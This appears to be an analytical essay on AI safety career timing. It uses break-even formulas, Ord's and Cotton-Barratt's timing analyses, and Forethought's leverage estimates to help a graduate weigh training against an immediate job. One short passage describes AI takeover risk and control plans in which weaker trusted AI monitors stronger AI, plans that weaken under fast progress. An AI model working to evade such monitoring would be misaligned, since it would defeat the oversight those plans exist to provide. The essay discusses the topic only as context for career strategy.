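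Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, raised a harder objection. They expect the best three participants in a group of 15 to matter more than the other 12 combined, and a comparison at the cut-off doesn't measure the effect on those three. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The effect at the cut-off is still the relevant one for an applicant who isn't sure of getting in.

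An older outside estimate gives a sense of how much participants' outcomes could differ from a programme's effect on them. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks, commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, published in January 2024. Arb traced 101 past participants and found that about two-thirds had written something about AI. Only 21 had gone from no publications in the area to at least one, not counting their camp projects. Arb then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. It estimated that the camp had this effect on 5–10% of participants. Arb had no control group either, and because it counted only new researchers, it would have missed anyone who would have become a researcher anyway but did so sooner because of the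 camp.

None of this measures how much more a person can do after training. Ngo's tentative guess of a more than tenfold gain was about years of successful work elsewhere, not a course or fellowship. Fellows also benefit partly by gaining evidence of ability they already had. In the 2025 MATS survey, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. A reference can help someone get a better job sooner without making them better at research.

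So the graduate has to guess whether her two-year programme would make her, say, twice or five times as useful, because she can't work it out from any published figure. She could learn more by asking people who finished the programme a year or two ago what they now do without supervision, and asking the same of engineers who took a job like the one on offer.

### Becoming an expert within a year

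In mid-2026, some people in AI policy were making a much more encouraging claim. They said that many people who were smart but not geniuses had gone, within 12 months, from knowing very little to being a top expert in some niche and contributing significantly to policy.

Someone can plausibly become useful quickly on questions that are both new and narrow. If a problem has only existed for two years, nobody can be more than two years ahead. If only a few dozen documents discuss it, a focused person can read them all in a few months. For example, someone could study the existing proposals for what an AI company should have to report after a safety incident, compare them with the rules for aviation or medicine, and write something that officials would find useful. Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI worked in a similar way because few people were covering the subject, although he could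 already read Chinese.

Getting a legislature to adopt the reporting rule, however, takes knowledge that a year of reading won't supply. The people MATS interviewed said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how policy gets made. Much of that knowledge, along with a sense of political timing, comes from mentors and internships in government. A year is also too short to catch up with the leading experts in older fields such as cybersecurity, who have decades of practice.

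The 12-month claim also rests on one observer's memory of people who succeeded, without a count of how many tried. "Top expert" can be a low bar. If six people in the world work on a question, a competent newcomer is in the top ten on the first day. Their work can still be valuable if someone in power needs an answer, but they have to pick a question that will matter, which may take more experience than answering it.

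### The shortage of supervisors

Most of these routes depend on an experienced person having time to teach. MATS interviewees described the shortage of such people as a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need very little supervision, which makes it hard for anyone to get the supervised experience that would qualify them.

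Training a fellow takes money, but the mentor's time matters more. MATS's stipend and computing budget come to roughly $30,000 per fellow for ten weeks, before housing, meals and travel. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, who give up time they could spend on their own research. Kidd describes mentors, not fellows, as the programme's main client, and says strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows.

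The admissions figures partly support him. In summer 2026, 804 applicants reached the final stage, where mentors review candidates for their own projects. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and 63 of those went on a waiting list, so at least 63 people did not get an offer straight away even though a mentor wanted them. The figures don't show how many of the other 615 a mentor would have taken with more time. Some programmes leave places empty because too few applicants meet their standard, so we can't assume that a shortage of mentors explains every rejection.

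Programs can add places, as Pivotal did when it went from 15 in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Its rough guess is that acceptance rates across the field stayed about the same over two years because places grew along with interest. But Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and most of them will then want a job with a supervisor. The graduate's engineering offer comes with a lead researcher. If that researcher would really spend an hour or two a week on her work, she has something that most of MATS's 2,203 applicants were trying to get.

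### What AI tools speed up

A student can now ask an AI model at any hour to explain a paper, find the bug in an exercise or set a harder one, without taking up a mentor's time. This should shorten the parts of training spent learning known material, and ARENA's surveys weakly suggest that it has. Participants in its sixth course thought they would have needed 3.5 weeks to learn the interpretability material on their own. That estimate fell to 3.2 weeks in the seventh course and 2.4 in the eighth. Better AI tutors could explain the drop, but the eighth group was also ARENA's most academically senior and might have learned faster anyway.

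Writing code with AI and judging that code are different skills. Several of the organisations MATS interviewed found that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones. Senior engineers notice and correct the AI's bad designs, while juniors often accept them and build on them until somebody has to rewrite the whole thing. The interviews took place a year ago and the tools have improved a lot since, so juniors may now be able to accept more of the output without causing problems, but they still have to recognise when the AI is wrong.

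The same interviewees described research taste as perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to find. It means knowing which questions are promising, how big a project should be and what to drop. People mostly learn it by choosing what to work on, waiting to see how it turns out and hearing from a better researcher why it failed. AI can shorten the wait by running experiments faster, but it does less to shorten the time another person needs to decide whether to trust you. Some employers told MATS that even a three-month fellowship project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision.

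The graduate may therefore not want to spend two years on coursework she could now finish in months. Two years may be a reasonable time to learn to lead research, provided the programme lets her choose projects early and complete several of them.

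## Calculating whether training pays off in time

The graduate can calculate how much more useful two years of training would have to make her to be worth the delay, even though nobody can tell her how much it actually would. If she would need to become only 20% more useful, she can probably go ahead without knowing her exact gain. If she would need to become ten times more useful, she can probably rule the training out.

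### Ord's 2014 analysis

An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that a year of work against such risks can be worth far more at one time than at another.

An effect Ord calls nearsightedness favours waiting, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what will help. Someone could spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then find that a different part of AI mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that researching a specific risk in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of researching it later.

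Four other effects favour starting early. Course setting means working out whether you are heading in the right direction, and an early correction prevents more wasted work. Self-improvement includes education, better time management and political influence, which are all more useful the longer you have to use them. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. The last effect is serial depth, which means that some projects have stages that can't overlap, just as the tenth floor of a skyscraper can't be built before the ninth.

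Ord concluded that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and do more of the research on specific risks in the decades after that. His advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and on a subgroup of leading researchers, whose estimate was 2050.

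If only a few years remain, growth loses the most value. An effort that grows by 15% a year becomes about 66 times as large in 30 years, but only 1.5 times as large in three. Self-improvement is also worth less, because there are fewer years to use a new skill. Nearsightedness is less of a problem too, which removes much of the reason to postpone direct work. Researchers can now run experiments on advanced AI, whereas in 2014 they had to guess what it would look like. Course setting has less to offer in total, but spending a few weeks on it is still a small loss compared with spending one of three remaining years on the wrong problem.

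Serial depth, the number of stages that must be done one after another, matters more when timelines are short. Ord was least certain about this effect, and he noted that examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most. A two-year lead time hardly matters if you have 30 years, but if you have three, a project with two one-year stages has to start within the next twelve months to finish in time.

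Ord's advice also took little account of how uncertain AI's arrival date was. In his reply, *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out that this uncertainty is a reason to do more direct work soon. AI might arrive before a long preparation pays off, and that possibility reduces the value of distant benefits just as a discount rate does. He could say then that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come after the next 20 years than during them, but the discount is much steeper now.

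### A break-even rule

Suppose the deadline, if it hasn't arrived yet, is equally likely to arrive in any given year. If the median time until it arrives is M years, the chance that it is still ahead halves every M years, so after t years it is 2^(−t/M).

A person who starts now and does one unit of useful work a year can expect to do M/ln 2 units before the deadline, or about 1.44 × M. Another person trains for s years, produces nothing in that time, and then does k units a year. The chance that this person finishes before the deadline is 2^(−s/M). If they do, they can expect just as many further years as someone starting today, because the yearly chance has not changed. Their expected total is therefore k × 2^(−s/M) × M/ln 2. This is larger than the first person's total only if

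k > 2^(s/M).

The table shows how many times more useful training must make someone under this rule.

| Median deadline | Chance each year | 1 year of training | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 1.41 | 2.00 | 5.66 |
| 4 years | 16% | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2.38 |
| 12 years | 6% | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.33 |

If someone expects the deadline in about four years, two years of training is worth it if it improves their output by 41%. Their output doesn't have to double, even though training uses up half of the four years, because the deadline has a 50% chance of being more than four years away. In some of those cases it is ten or fifteen years away, which leaves a long time to use the training.

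The doubling would be right if the deadline were fixed. For someone who knew they had exactly four years, s years of training would have to multiply their output by 4/(4 − s) to make up for the time spent training. That factor is 1.33 for one year and 2 for two years. Five years of training could never make up for the lost time, because it would end after the deadline. But a person who says "we have about four years" could mean a fixed deadline or an uncertain one. A fixed deadline rules out a five-year doctorate, while an uncertain one means the doctorate would have to increase their output by a large factor to be worthwhile.

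The rule still holds if output keeps growing after training. If the yearly chance of AI arriving is constant, delaying a whole career by s years multiplies its expected value by 2^(−s/M), however steeply output rises, except for any years lost to retirement at the end. In one online discussion of policy careers, someone modelled a 5% yearly chance of AI arriving and a person whose productivity grows by 30% a year until it reaches 100 times its starting level. A one-year delay reduced the person's lifetime impact by 6.6%. The chance of AI arriving accounts for 5 percentage points of this, and retirement after 40 years would account for roughly the rest.

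Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a similar calculation about doctorates in 2023, in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*. He assumed for simplicity that work done after AGI is worthless, though he thought this very unlikely. The Metaculus forecast he used gave a 41% chance that AGI was more than six years away and a 9% chance that it already existed. If we leave out the second possibility, a six-year delay keeps 41/91, or 45%, of the value of someone's later work. A doctorate that slightly more than doubled the person's impact would therefore be worth the delay. Lawsen warned against taking the Metaculus numbers at face value.

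Economists expect people to adjust in the same way when they have less time to live. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, studied people at risk of Huntington disease, an inherited neurological disorder that shortens life. Among people who started with identical risks, those who turned out to have the mutation completed less education and job training than those who didn't. A 10% drop in life expectancy went with a drop of about 10% in demand for college. This is good evidence that people cut back on training when they expect less time to use it, though it doesn't show whether they cut back by the right amount.

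Donors face a related choice between spending money on safety now and investing it to spend more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice. If making AGI safe is moderately difficult, moving the median date for AGI from 2050 to 2030 raises the model's best spending rate for the rest of the 2020s from about 10% of a donor's capital a year to about 30%. Donors have one advantage over students, which is that they can spend most of their remaining money once AGI is obviously close, while students can't fit ten years of work into the last six months.

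### Training that produces something, and jobs that teach

Fellows and doctoral students get useful research done while they train, and Lawsen thinks a doctorate is usually more like an entry-level research job than extra years of school. If a trainee produces a fraction a of what they would have produced in a job, the threshold becomes

k > a + (1 − a) × 2^(s/M).

With a four-year median timeline, someone who trains for two years at half output breaks even if they become 1.21 times as useful, compared with 1.41 times if they produce nothing while training. An engineer who studies one day a week for four years gives up a fifth of her output during that time and breaks even if she ends up 1.2 times as useful.

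The graduate's engineering job would teach her something as well, so it isn't fair to compare a trained researcher with an engineer who never improves. If two years in the job would make her g times as useful as she is today, the training has to achieve

k > g + (1 − a) × (2^(s/M) − 1).

Suppose she would become 1.5 times as useful in the job. With a four-year median and half output during training, the programme would have to make her 1.71 times as useful as she is now.

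She can also replace the constant yearly chance with the early and late forecasts she used to estimate her deadline. Under the early forecast, she can expect about 3.2 years of work before the deadline over the next decade, about 2.0 of them after the two years of training. Dividing 3.2 by 2.0 gives a threshold of 1.6 for training with no output. Under the late forecast, she can expect 8.0 years, 6.1 of them after training, so the threshold is 1.3. The next table repeats the calculation for training at half output and for a job that teaches.

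| Forecast | No output in training, job teaches nothing | Half output, job teaches nothing | Half output, job makes her 1.5 times as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Equal mix | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Late | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

In the last column, switching from the late forecast to the early one raises the threshold by only about 0.1, while switching from a job that teaches nothing to one that teaches a fair amount raises it by 0.5. So she would learn more from finding out how much engineers improve on that team than from reading about timelines for another month.

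These figures are averages. Under the early forecast, there is still a 60% chance that the deadline passes before she finishes, and if the training produces nothing along the way, she would then have contributed nothing. The average looks acceptable because she might do a great deal in the other 40% of cases. The job is the better choice for someone who cares most about being reasonably sure of contributing something, even if the average slightly favours training.

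### How much the assumed gain matters

In 2026 a first-year university student published a simpler calculation with made-up numbers. The student compared moving quickly into technical safety research with staying at university to build foundations, and treated short and medium timelines as equally likely.

| | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
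| Build foundations | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Building foundations is clearly the better plan. If p is the probability of short timelines, the two plans have equal expected value when 5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p), which gives p = 48/53. The student would have to be more than about 91% confident in short timelines for sprinting to be the better choice, and thought that nobody should be that confident about something so uncertain.

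The conclusion relies almost entirely on the payoff of 50, which makes a student with good foundations 25 times as valuable as a sprinter if timelines turn out to be medium. If we cut the 50 to 10, the student is still five times as valuable under medium timelines, but the break-even probability of short timelines falls to 8/13, or about 62%. Plenty of people are at least that confident in short timelines. At 80% confidence, sprinting has an expected payoff of 4.4, while building foundations has an expected payoff of 10 with the original numbers and 2 with the revised ones.

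The sprinter's payoff of 2 under medium timelines also looks low. The student assumed sprinters would use up their savings without acquiring deep foundations. Some would, but others would find a job and learn there. If sprinting were worth 5 on either timeline and foundations were worth 10, the break-even point would drop to 50%.

In his May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd guessed that someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Under the threshold rule, a ten-year delay with no output requires a 5.7-fold gain if the median is four years and a 32-fold gain if it is two. Todd's lower figure of 10 is enough in the first case but not the second.

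He was describing someone who had reached a really influential position, which many people don't do in ten years in government. If a tenfold gain over a decade compounds at a steady rate, it is about 1.6 times every two years, and a hundredfold gain is about 2.5 times. For two years of training to pay off, the gain has to exceed 1.41 times with a four-year median and 2 times with a two-year median, so even optimistic guesses about experience don't settle the matter for someone with a short median.

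The graduate also has to allow for the chance that she finishes the training but can't get a research lead role. Suppose she would then go back to engineering at her present level. If leading research would make her three times as useful as she is now, then with a four-year median and no output during training, she needs at least a 21% chance of getting the role for the training to pay off. If it would make her only twice as useful, she needs at least a 41% chance. With a two-year median, these thresholds rise to 50% and 100%.

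The forum post *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* uses a related model for people applying for safety jobs while living on their savings. The faster they spend their savings, or the more heavily they discount the future, the more likely each application must be to succeed for them to break even. The post adds that twenty applications to different employers give someone fewer than twenty independent chances, because a weakness that puts off one employer will probably put off others.

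### Projects that pay off all at once

In *Broad Timelines*, his essay for Forethought, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, because the author has to plan it, get a contract and write it, then wait for the publisher and for readers. After finishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight.

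Ord sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a new book has about an 80% chance of arriving in time, which cuts its expected value by about 20%. To make up for that, the book would need to be only 1.25 times as good as whatever he could finish straight away. That penalty is small compared with the differences between projects, and Ord says a person's best option is commonly several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for timelines.

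The 80% depends on Ord's late forecast. Under the early forecast, only a 25% chance remains after five years, so a book would have to be four times as good as the immediate alternative. That probably rules out most books, though not all of them. Ord also accepts that direct safety work may be worth more now because fewer people are doing it than will be later, and that this can count against a slow project more than the risk of missing the deadline does.

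The same arithmetic applies to founding an organisation or a research field, which Ord includes among the projects that take years to produce results. These projects can grow after they start. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined since. A founder who expects growth like that can accept a high chance of being too late, although most new organisations never grow that much.

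### Where the rule goes wrong

Assuming a constant yearly chance fits some forecasts badly. The early forecast has a median of about one year, so under the rule, two years of training would have to quadruple the graduate's output. When she used the forecast itself, the threshold was only 1.6. The yearly chance that the deadline arrives starts at 50% but falls to about 10% after the fifth year, so if it doesn't arrive in the first few years, she will probably have many more. This long tail makes training look much better, but it's also the least trustworthy part of the forecast. If she counts only the next five years, the threshold rises to 2.2.

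The rule can also fail to fit a forecast in the opposite way. Someone might think AI is very unlikely to reach the milestone in the next two years but very likely to reach it in the two years after that. This is close to having a fixed deadline, so they should use the higher thresholds for fixed deadlines.

Retirement matters more on long timelines. A 25-year-old with a four-year median can ignore it, because AI will almost certainly reach the milestone before they retire. A 55-year-old with a 12-year median who plans to retire in ten years would have to become 2.33 times as useful for five years of training to break even, compared with 1.33 times for someone with the same median who never retired.

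The rule also assumes that trained people keep their advantage, although AI may learn to do what they trained for. Suppose that the extra usefulness someone gains from training halves every H years. The threshold then becomes

k > 1 + (2^(s/M) − 1) × (1 + M/H).

| Two years of training, no output | Skills last | Advantage halves every 4 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-year median | 1.41 | 1.83 | 2.24 |
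| 12-year median | 1.12 | 1.49 | 1.86 |

If skills lose half their advantage every two years, training must nearly double a person's output to pay off, even if their median timeline is 12 years, because the skill becomes obsolete long before then. Cook and Corlouer account for the same problem in their model for donors, in which safety research can lose value as the methods used to build AI change.

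The economics paper *Training in the Age of AI* starts from the observation that juniors have traditionally done menial tasks in exchange for training, and that AI is taking over many of those tasks. Its model compares the output of a fully trained graduate with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the graduate produces more than about 2.7 times as much, careers in the model are guaranteed to be at least as profitable as they were before AI. The model is about pay, so it can't be used to predict whether someone will finish training before a deadline. But it suggests that training holds its value best in fields where experts are far better than beginners, and research leadership is plausibly one of them.

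One way to reduce the risk is to learn things that stay useful as AI improves. In 2014 Ord recommended building general resources, such as money and political influence, because people can redirect them when priorities change. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* recommends learning to use AI to solve real problems, and notes that people can probably do this in the job they already have. For the graduate, that counts slightly in favour of the engineering offer.

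The value of the same person's work may also change from year to year. A commenter on Lawsen's post argued that, because the field is growing, doing a year of community-building one year earlier makes it 10–20% more valuable. The commenter thought direct research could also benefit from an early start, because 100 people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as 10 people working for ten. If work is worth 15% more for each year earlier it is done, the threshold for two years of training with a four-year median rises from 1.41 to 1.87. Lawsen replied that people working just before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like. He added that research leads may become more effective as the field grows, since it has mostly grown by adding junior people who need direction. Neither measured these effects, so it would be a mistake to build the 15% into every calculation.

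Finally, the rule treats training as a single commitment, but people can quit. Lawsen pointed out that it is easier to drop out of a doctorate than to get into one. If the evidence for an early deadline gets stronger six months into the programme, the graduate can leave and look for a job, having lost six months instead of two years. This makes training less risky than the tables suggest, provided that the warning comes long enough before AGI for her to switch and a job is still available when she leaves.

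### If impact comes in windows

All these calculations assume that useful work accumulates fairly evenly. Some people in AI policy think that most of a person's impact will come in a few short, unpredictable windows, such as the weeks after an AI incident when governments suddenly want proposals. They compare the coming years to March 2020, when some of the people who mattered most in the COVID response had spent years writing pandemic plans, and others happened to be in the right place and reacted quickly. They were not necessarily the most credentialed epidemiologists. On this view, people should prepare broadly, stay close to where decisions are made and keep themselves free to move, and a six-year doctorate with no useful output along the way would be a very bad plan.

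If windows open at random but at a steady average rate, this argument doesn't change the threshold for k. A person who trains for two years misses, on average, the same share of windows as of working time. The outcome does become less certain, because someone who can expect only two or three windows in a career might miss them all.

The threshold changes if the windows come early. Suppose the graduate thinks that 60% of the total value of the windows she could use will come in the next two years. If she can't respond to any of them during training, she has to be 2.5 times as effective in the later ones to make up for it. If she could take a few months away from the programme when a window opened, and do 80% as well in the early windows as if she had been working all along, the figure falls to 1.3.

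The experience of 2020 also gives some support to training, since people had spent years writing pandemic plans before anyone needed them. A job would not guarantee that she was free to respond, because an engineer in the middle of a large experiment might find it harder to get away than a student would. Before accepting either offer, she should ask whether she could leave for three months at short notice and still have a place to come back to.

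## Choosing which timeline to aim at

A year of the graduate's work might matter much more on some timelines than on others, which the break-even rule didn't account for. If so, she shouldn't necessarily plan for the most likely timeline.

The expected value of aiming at a timeline is its probability multiplied by a researcher's leverage, meaning how much she could change the outcome if that timeline turned out to be true. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI reaches her milestone within three years and a 70% chance that it takes longer. She is choosing between a project that helps only if AI comes early and one that helps only if it comes late. If the early project would do three units of good when needed and the late one would do one, their expected values are 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. She should choose the early project, even though there is a 70% chance it won't be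 needed. The late project would be better if the early one had less than about 2.3 times its leverage.

A threefold difference could arise just because more people will work on the problem if there is more time. Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. Going from 100 years of work to 200 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If the late scenario will receive three times as much total work as the early one, an extra year of work on it is worth a third as much as an extra year on the early one.

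He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for rough estimates, counting the next 20 years as "soon" and the following 50 as "later". Their median guesses were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the later one would get ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these guesses extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

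His second model deliberately erred in the other direction. It assumed that work attracts more work, so that anyone who adds 1% to a field today leaves it 1% larger for good. In that model, the comparison depends on how much work each scenario has already had. The researchers' median guess was that the later one had received three times as much, which made extra work on it about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models. Different researchers' guesses could also give opposite answers, since their estimates of how much more work the later scenario would get ranged from 1.4 to 30 times.

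### Which timelines offer more leverage

Fewer people work on short-timeline scenarios, where the nearsightedness Ord described is also less of a problem. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse. Someone who mistakenly prepares for 2028 still has time to make a new plan, unlike someone who mistakenly prepares for 2040.

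The risk that AI takes control from people is probably higher on short timelines too. Many plans for preventing a takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, and these plans work less well if AI improves very quickly. Companies and governments would also have less warning.

Longer timelines give people more time to build up resources. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. The forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, explains that membership grew by 10–20% a year between 2015 and 2020, and that the money committed by donors grew by 24% a year, excluding funds from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. At those rates, the community would be two to six times as large in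 2035 as in 2027, and would have eight more years of research to draw on. MacAskill and Taylor accept that a movement can fizzle out or drift from its values, and they would lower the growth rate somewhat to account for this.

Longer timelines also suit projects with many steps that must happen one after another, and Delaney gives certain international agreements as an example. He adds that anyone who thinks the current US administration is unlikely to listen to AI safety advocates has another reason to prepare for a later administration.

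The overall level of risk can favour working on either short or long timelines. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will probably expect most of the danger to come from unusually short timelines, and should work on those. Someone who thinks short timelines are nearly hopeless has more reason to work on longer ones, where the outcome is still in doubt. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as people do more work, a little extra work raises a 50% chance about five times as much as it raises a 5% chance. The common argument for working on short timelines because they are riskier therefore weakens when the risk is so high that extra work makes little difference.

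### Forethought's estimate

MacAskill and Taylor compared three dates for fully automated AI research.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who leads** | Very likely a current American front-runner | Probably the US, with a substantial chance of China | The US and China about equally likely |
| **Progress afterwards** | Very fast, mostly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
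| **The world by then** | Much like early 2026, with little AI use outside software | AI has had about ten years to spread, and institutions are used to it | AI is a deep part of the economy, and the safety field has had 20 more years |

They then distinguished two ways of improving the long-term future. One is to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing people from using AI to stage a coup. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that there is no takeover.

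The split matters because solving one problem can be worth little if the other goes badly. Preventing a takeover achieves much less if a dictator controls the AI instead. People who argue that short timelines have more leverage usually compare how much risk they could remove, but not what the world would be like afterwards.

To estimate how good that world would be, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed four probabilities for each date. The "values" row is the chance that enough people with power hold values that would lead to a very good outcome after careful reflection. The "reflection" row is the chance that they then avoid mistakes that would prevent that outcome, such as fixing their values too early or failing to compromise with people who want something else. Every probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that things went well in the rows above.

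| Taylor's guess / MacAskill's guess | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't take control of nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Reflection | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Published result | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

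Multiplying the numbers in each column gives the value of the future on a scale where 1 is the best achievable. MacAskill's results for 2027 and 2035 are about a quarter of Taylor's or less, but the comparison between dates depends only on the ratios. The 2035 result is 1.29 times the 2027 result for Taylor and 1.54 times for MacAskill, which is the basis for the claim that the future is worth 30–50% more on medium timelines.

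Taylor showed how she reached some of her guesses. For 2027, she gave the US an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over everyone else, with a 22% risk of a coup if it did. She gave China a 10% chance of gaining such a lead, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it did. The combined risk is about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. Longer timelines reduce the risk of a coup in the US but give China more time to catch up, which is the main reason 2045 scores worst.

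The other rows are much less solid. Taylor describes her numbers for them as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. Most of the 30–50% comes from the values and reflection rows. If we give 2035 the same scores as 2027 for values and reflection, its advantage shrinks to about 4% on Taylor's numbers and 6% on MacAskill's.

There is also an arithmetic error. Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, so by her estimates the future is worth about 1.75 times as much on medium timelines as on long ones, instead of the published 1.93. The order of the dates stays the same. MacAskill and Taylor say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. They think the important point is that people should consider the value of the future at all, which seems right.

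If we accept the estimate and treat 2027 and 2035 as equally likely, someone working to prevent a takeover should aim at 2027 only if they could remove at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much risk in that scenario as in the 2035 one. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly do this. On short timelines, the field will probably run out of capable people before it runs out of money.

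The note recommends that funders, by contrast, aim closer to 2035. Spending tens of billions of dollars well in two years is hard, because new organisations need time to start and new researchers need time to train. A slower transition might also give funders an extended period in which to hire human-level AI researchers, paying for as many copies as they liked.

For people trying to make the future better if there is no takeover, it tentatively recommends aiming at timelines of ten years or more. A takeover is probably less likely on those timelines, so their improvements are more likely to matter. It is less clear that they could improve the future as much. They would understand the problems better, but they might have less influence, since many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies and would have fewer contacts in a government project or in China.

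When the note came out in January 2026, the short scenario, at the end of 2027, was almost two years away. It is now 13 months away. METR's report made that scenario look more likely, but a newcomer has also lost almost half the time to affect it.

### When your own impact will peak

Todd suggests asking which years will be your most impactful, instead of when AGI will arrive. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that for someone focused on AI, these will probably be the years just before and after AGI. He adds that a slow transition could leave important work for another 10 or 15 years. He thinks everyone should plan over at least five to ten years.

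He plans around three scenarios. In the shortest, AI companies automate AI research within one to four years, and AI then makes about five years of progress in a year or less. In the medium scenario, automation comes in the early 2030s, and progress afterwards depends on building many more chips, which might take three to ten years. In the longest, today's methods stop improving or become too expensive, and AI progress stalls, possibly for decades.

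A person's ability to help usually rises over time, while their leverage falls as more people join the field. If all years are equally likely, the best year to aim at is the one in which ability multiplied by leverage is highest. If leverage falls by 20% a year, ability has to grow by 25% a year to make up for it, so a person should aim later if they are still improving faster than that and sooner if they aren't. Todd told 80,000 Hours that the best year is where the curves for ability and leverage cross. That is a useful picture but not quite the right calculation, because the crossing point depends on the units used to draw the curves.

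All the numbers in this example, including those in the next table, are invented. A student, a mid-career engineer and a senior official all give the short, medium and long scenarios probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. If the same ability has three times as much leverage on short timelines as on long ones, and 1.5 times as much on medium ones as on long ones, then multiplying probability by leverage gives the scenarios weights of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The table shows each person's ability in each scenario multiplied by that scenario's weight.

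| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 | 5 × 0.6 = **3.0** | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 |
| Mid-career engineer | 4 × 1.2 = **4.8** | 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 |
| Senior official | 10 × 1.2 = **12.0** | 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |

The student should aim at the medium scenario, because an undergraduate who has just started might not have a degree by 2029 and has a lot to gain by waiting. The official should aim at the short one, because ten more years would add little ability and retirement would end most of it. The engineer should also aim at the short scenario, but it is a close call. If short timelines had 1.5 times the leverage of medium ones instead of twice as much, the engineer should aim at the medium scenario.

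This matches Todd's advice that younger people should generally focus on medium timelines and established people can focus on short ones. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* similarly suggests that people with some experience should apply for jobs after 20 to 200 hours of preparation, and that beginners who can't get an entry-level job or fellowship should spend one to three years building a skill.

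In a 2025 forum comment, Todd wrote that people could get "~10x more leverage" by investing in career capital, organisations or movement building, and that this could easily make up for the risk of being too late. By leverage he means roughly what the table calls ability. He said a tenfold gain was possible, not typical, and he didn't show how he got the figure. A gain that large would justify the delay for most students, but a student with a one-in-four chance of it, and otherwise no gain, would on average multiply their leverage by only 3.25.

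Delaney's simpler rule for the field as a whole is to aim at roughly the 30th percentile of your forecast, the date by which you think there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. If the graduate gives equal weight to her early and late forecasts, that date is around mid-2028, before she would finish her training. If she believes only the late one, it is around 2034. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that people should weigh their impact across all timelines.

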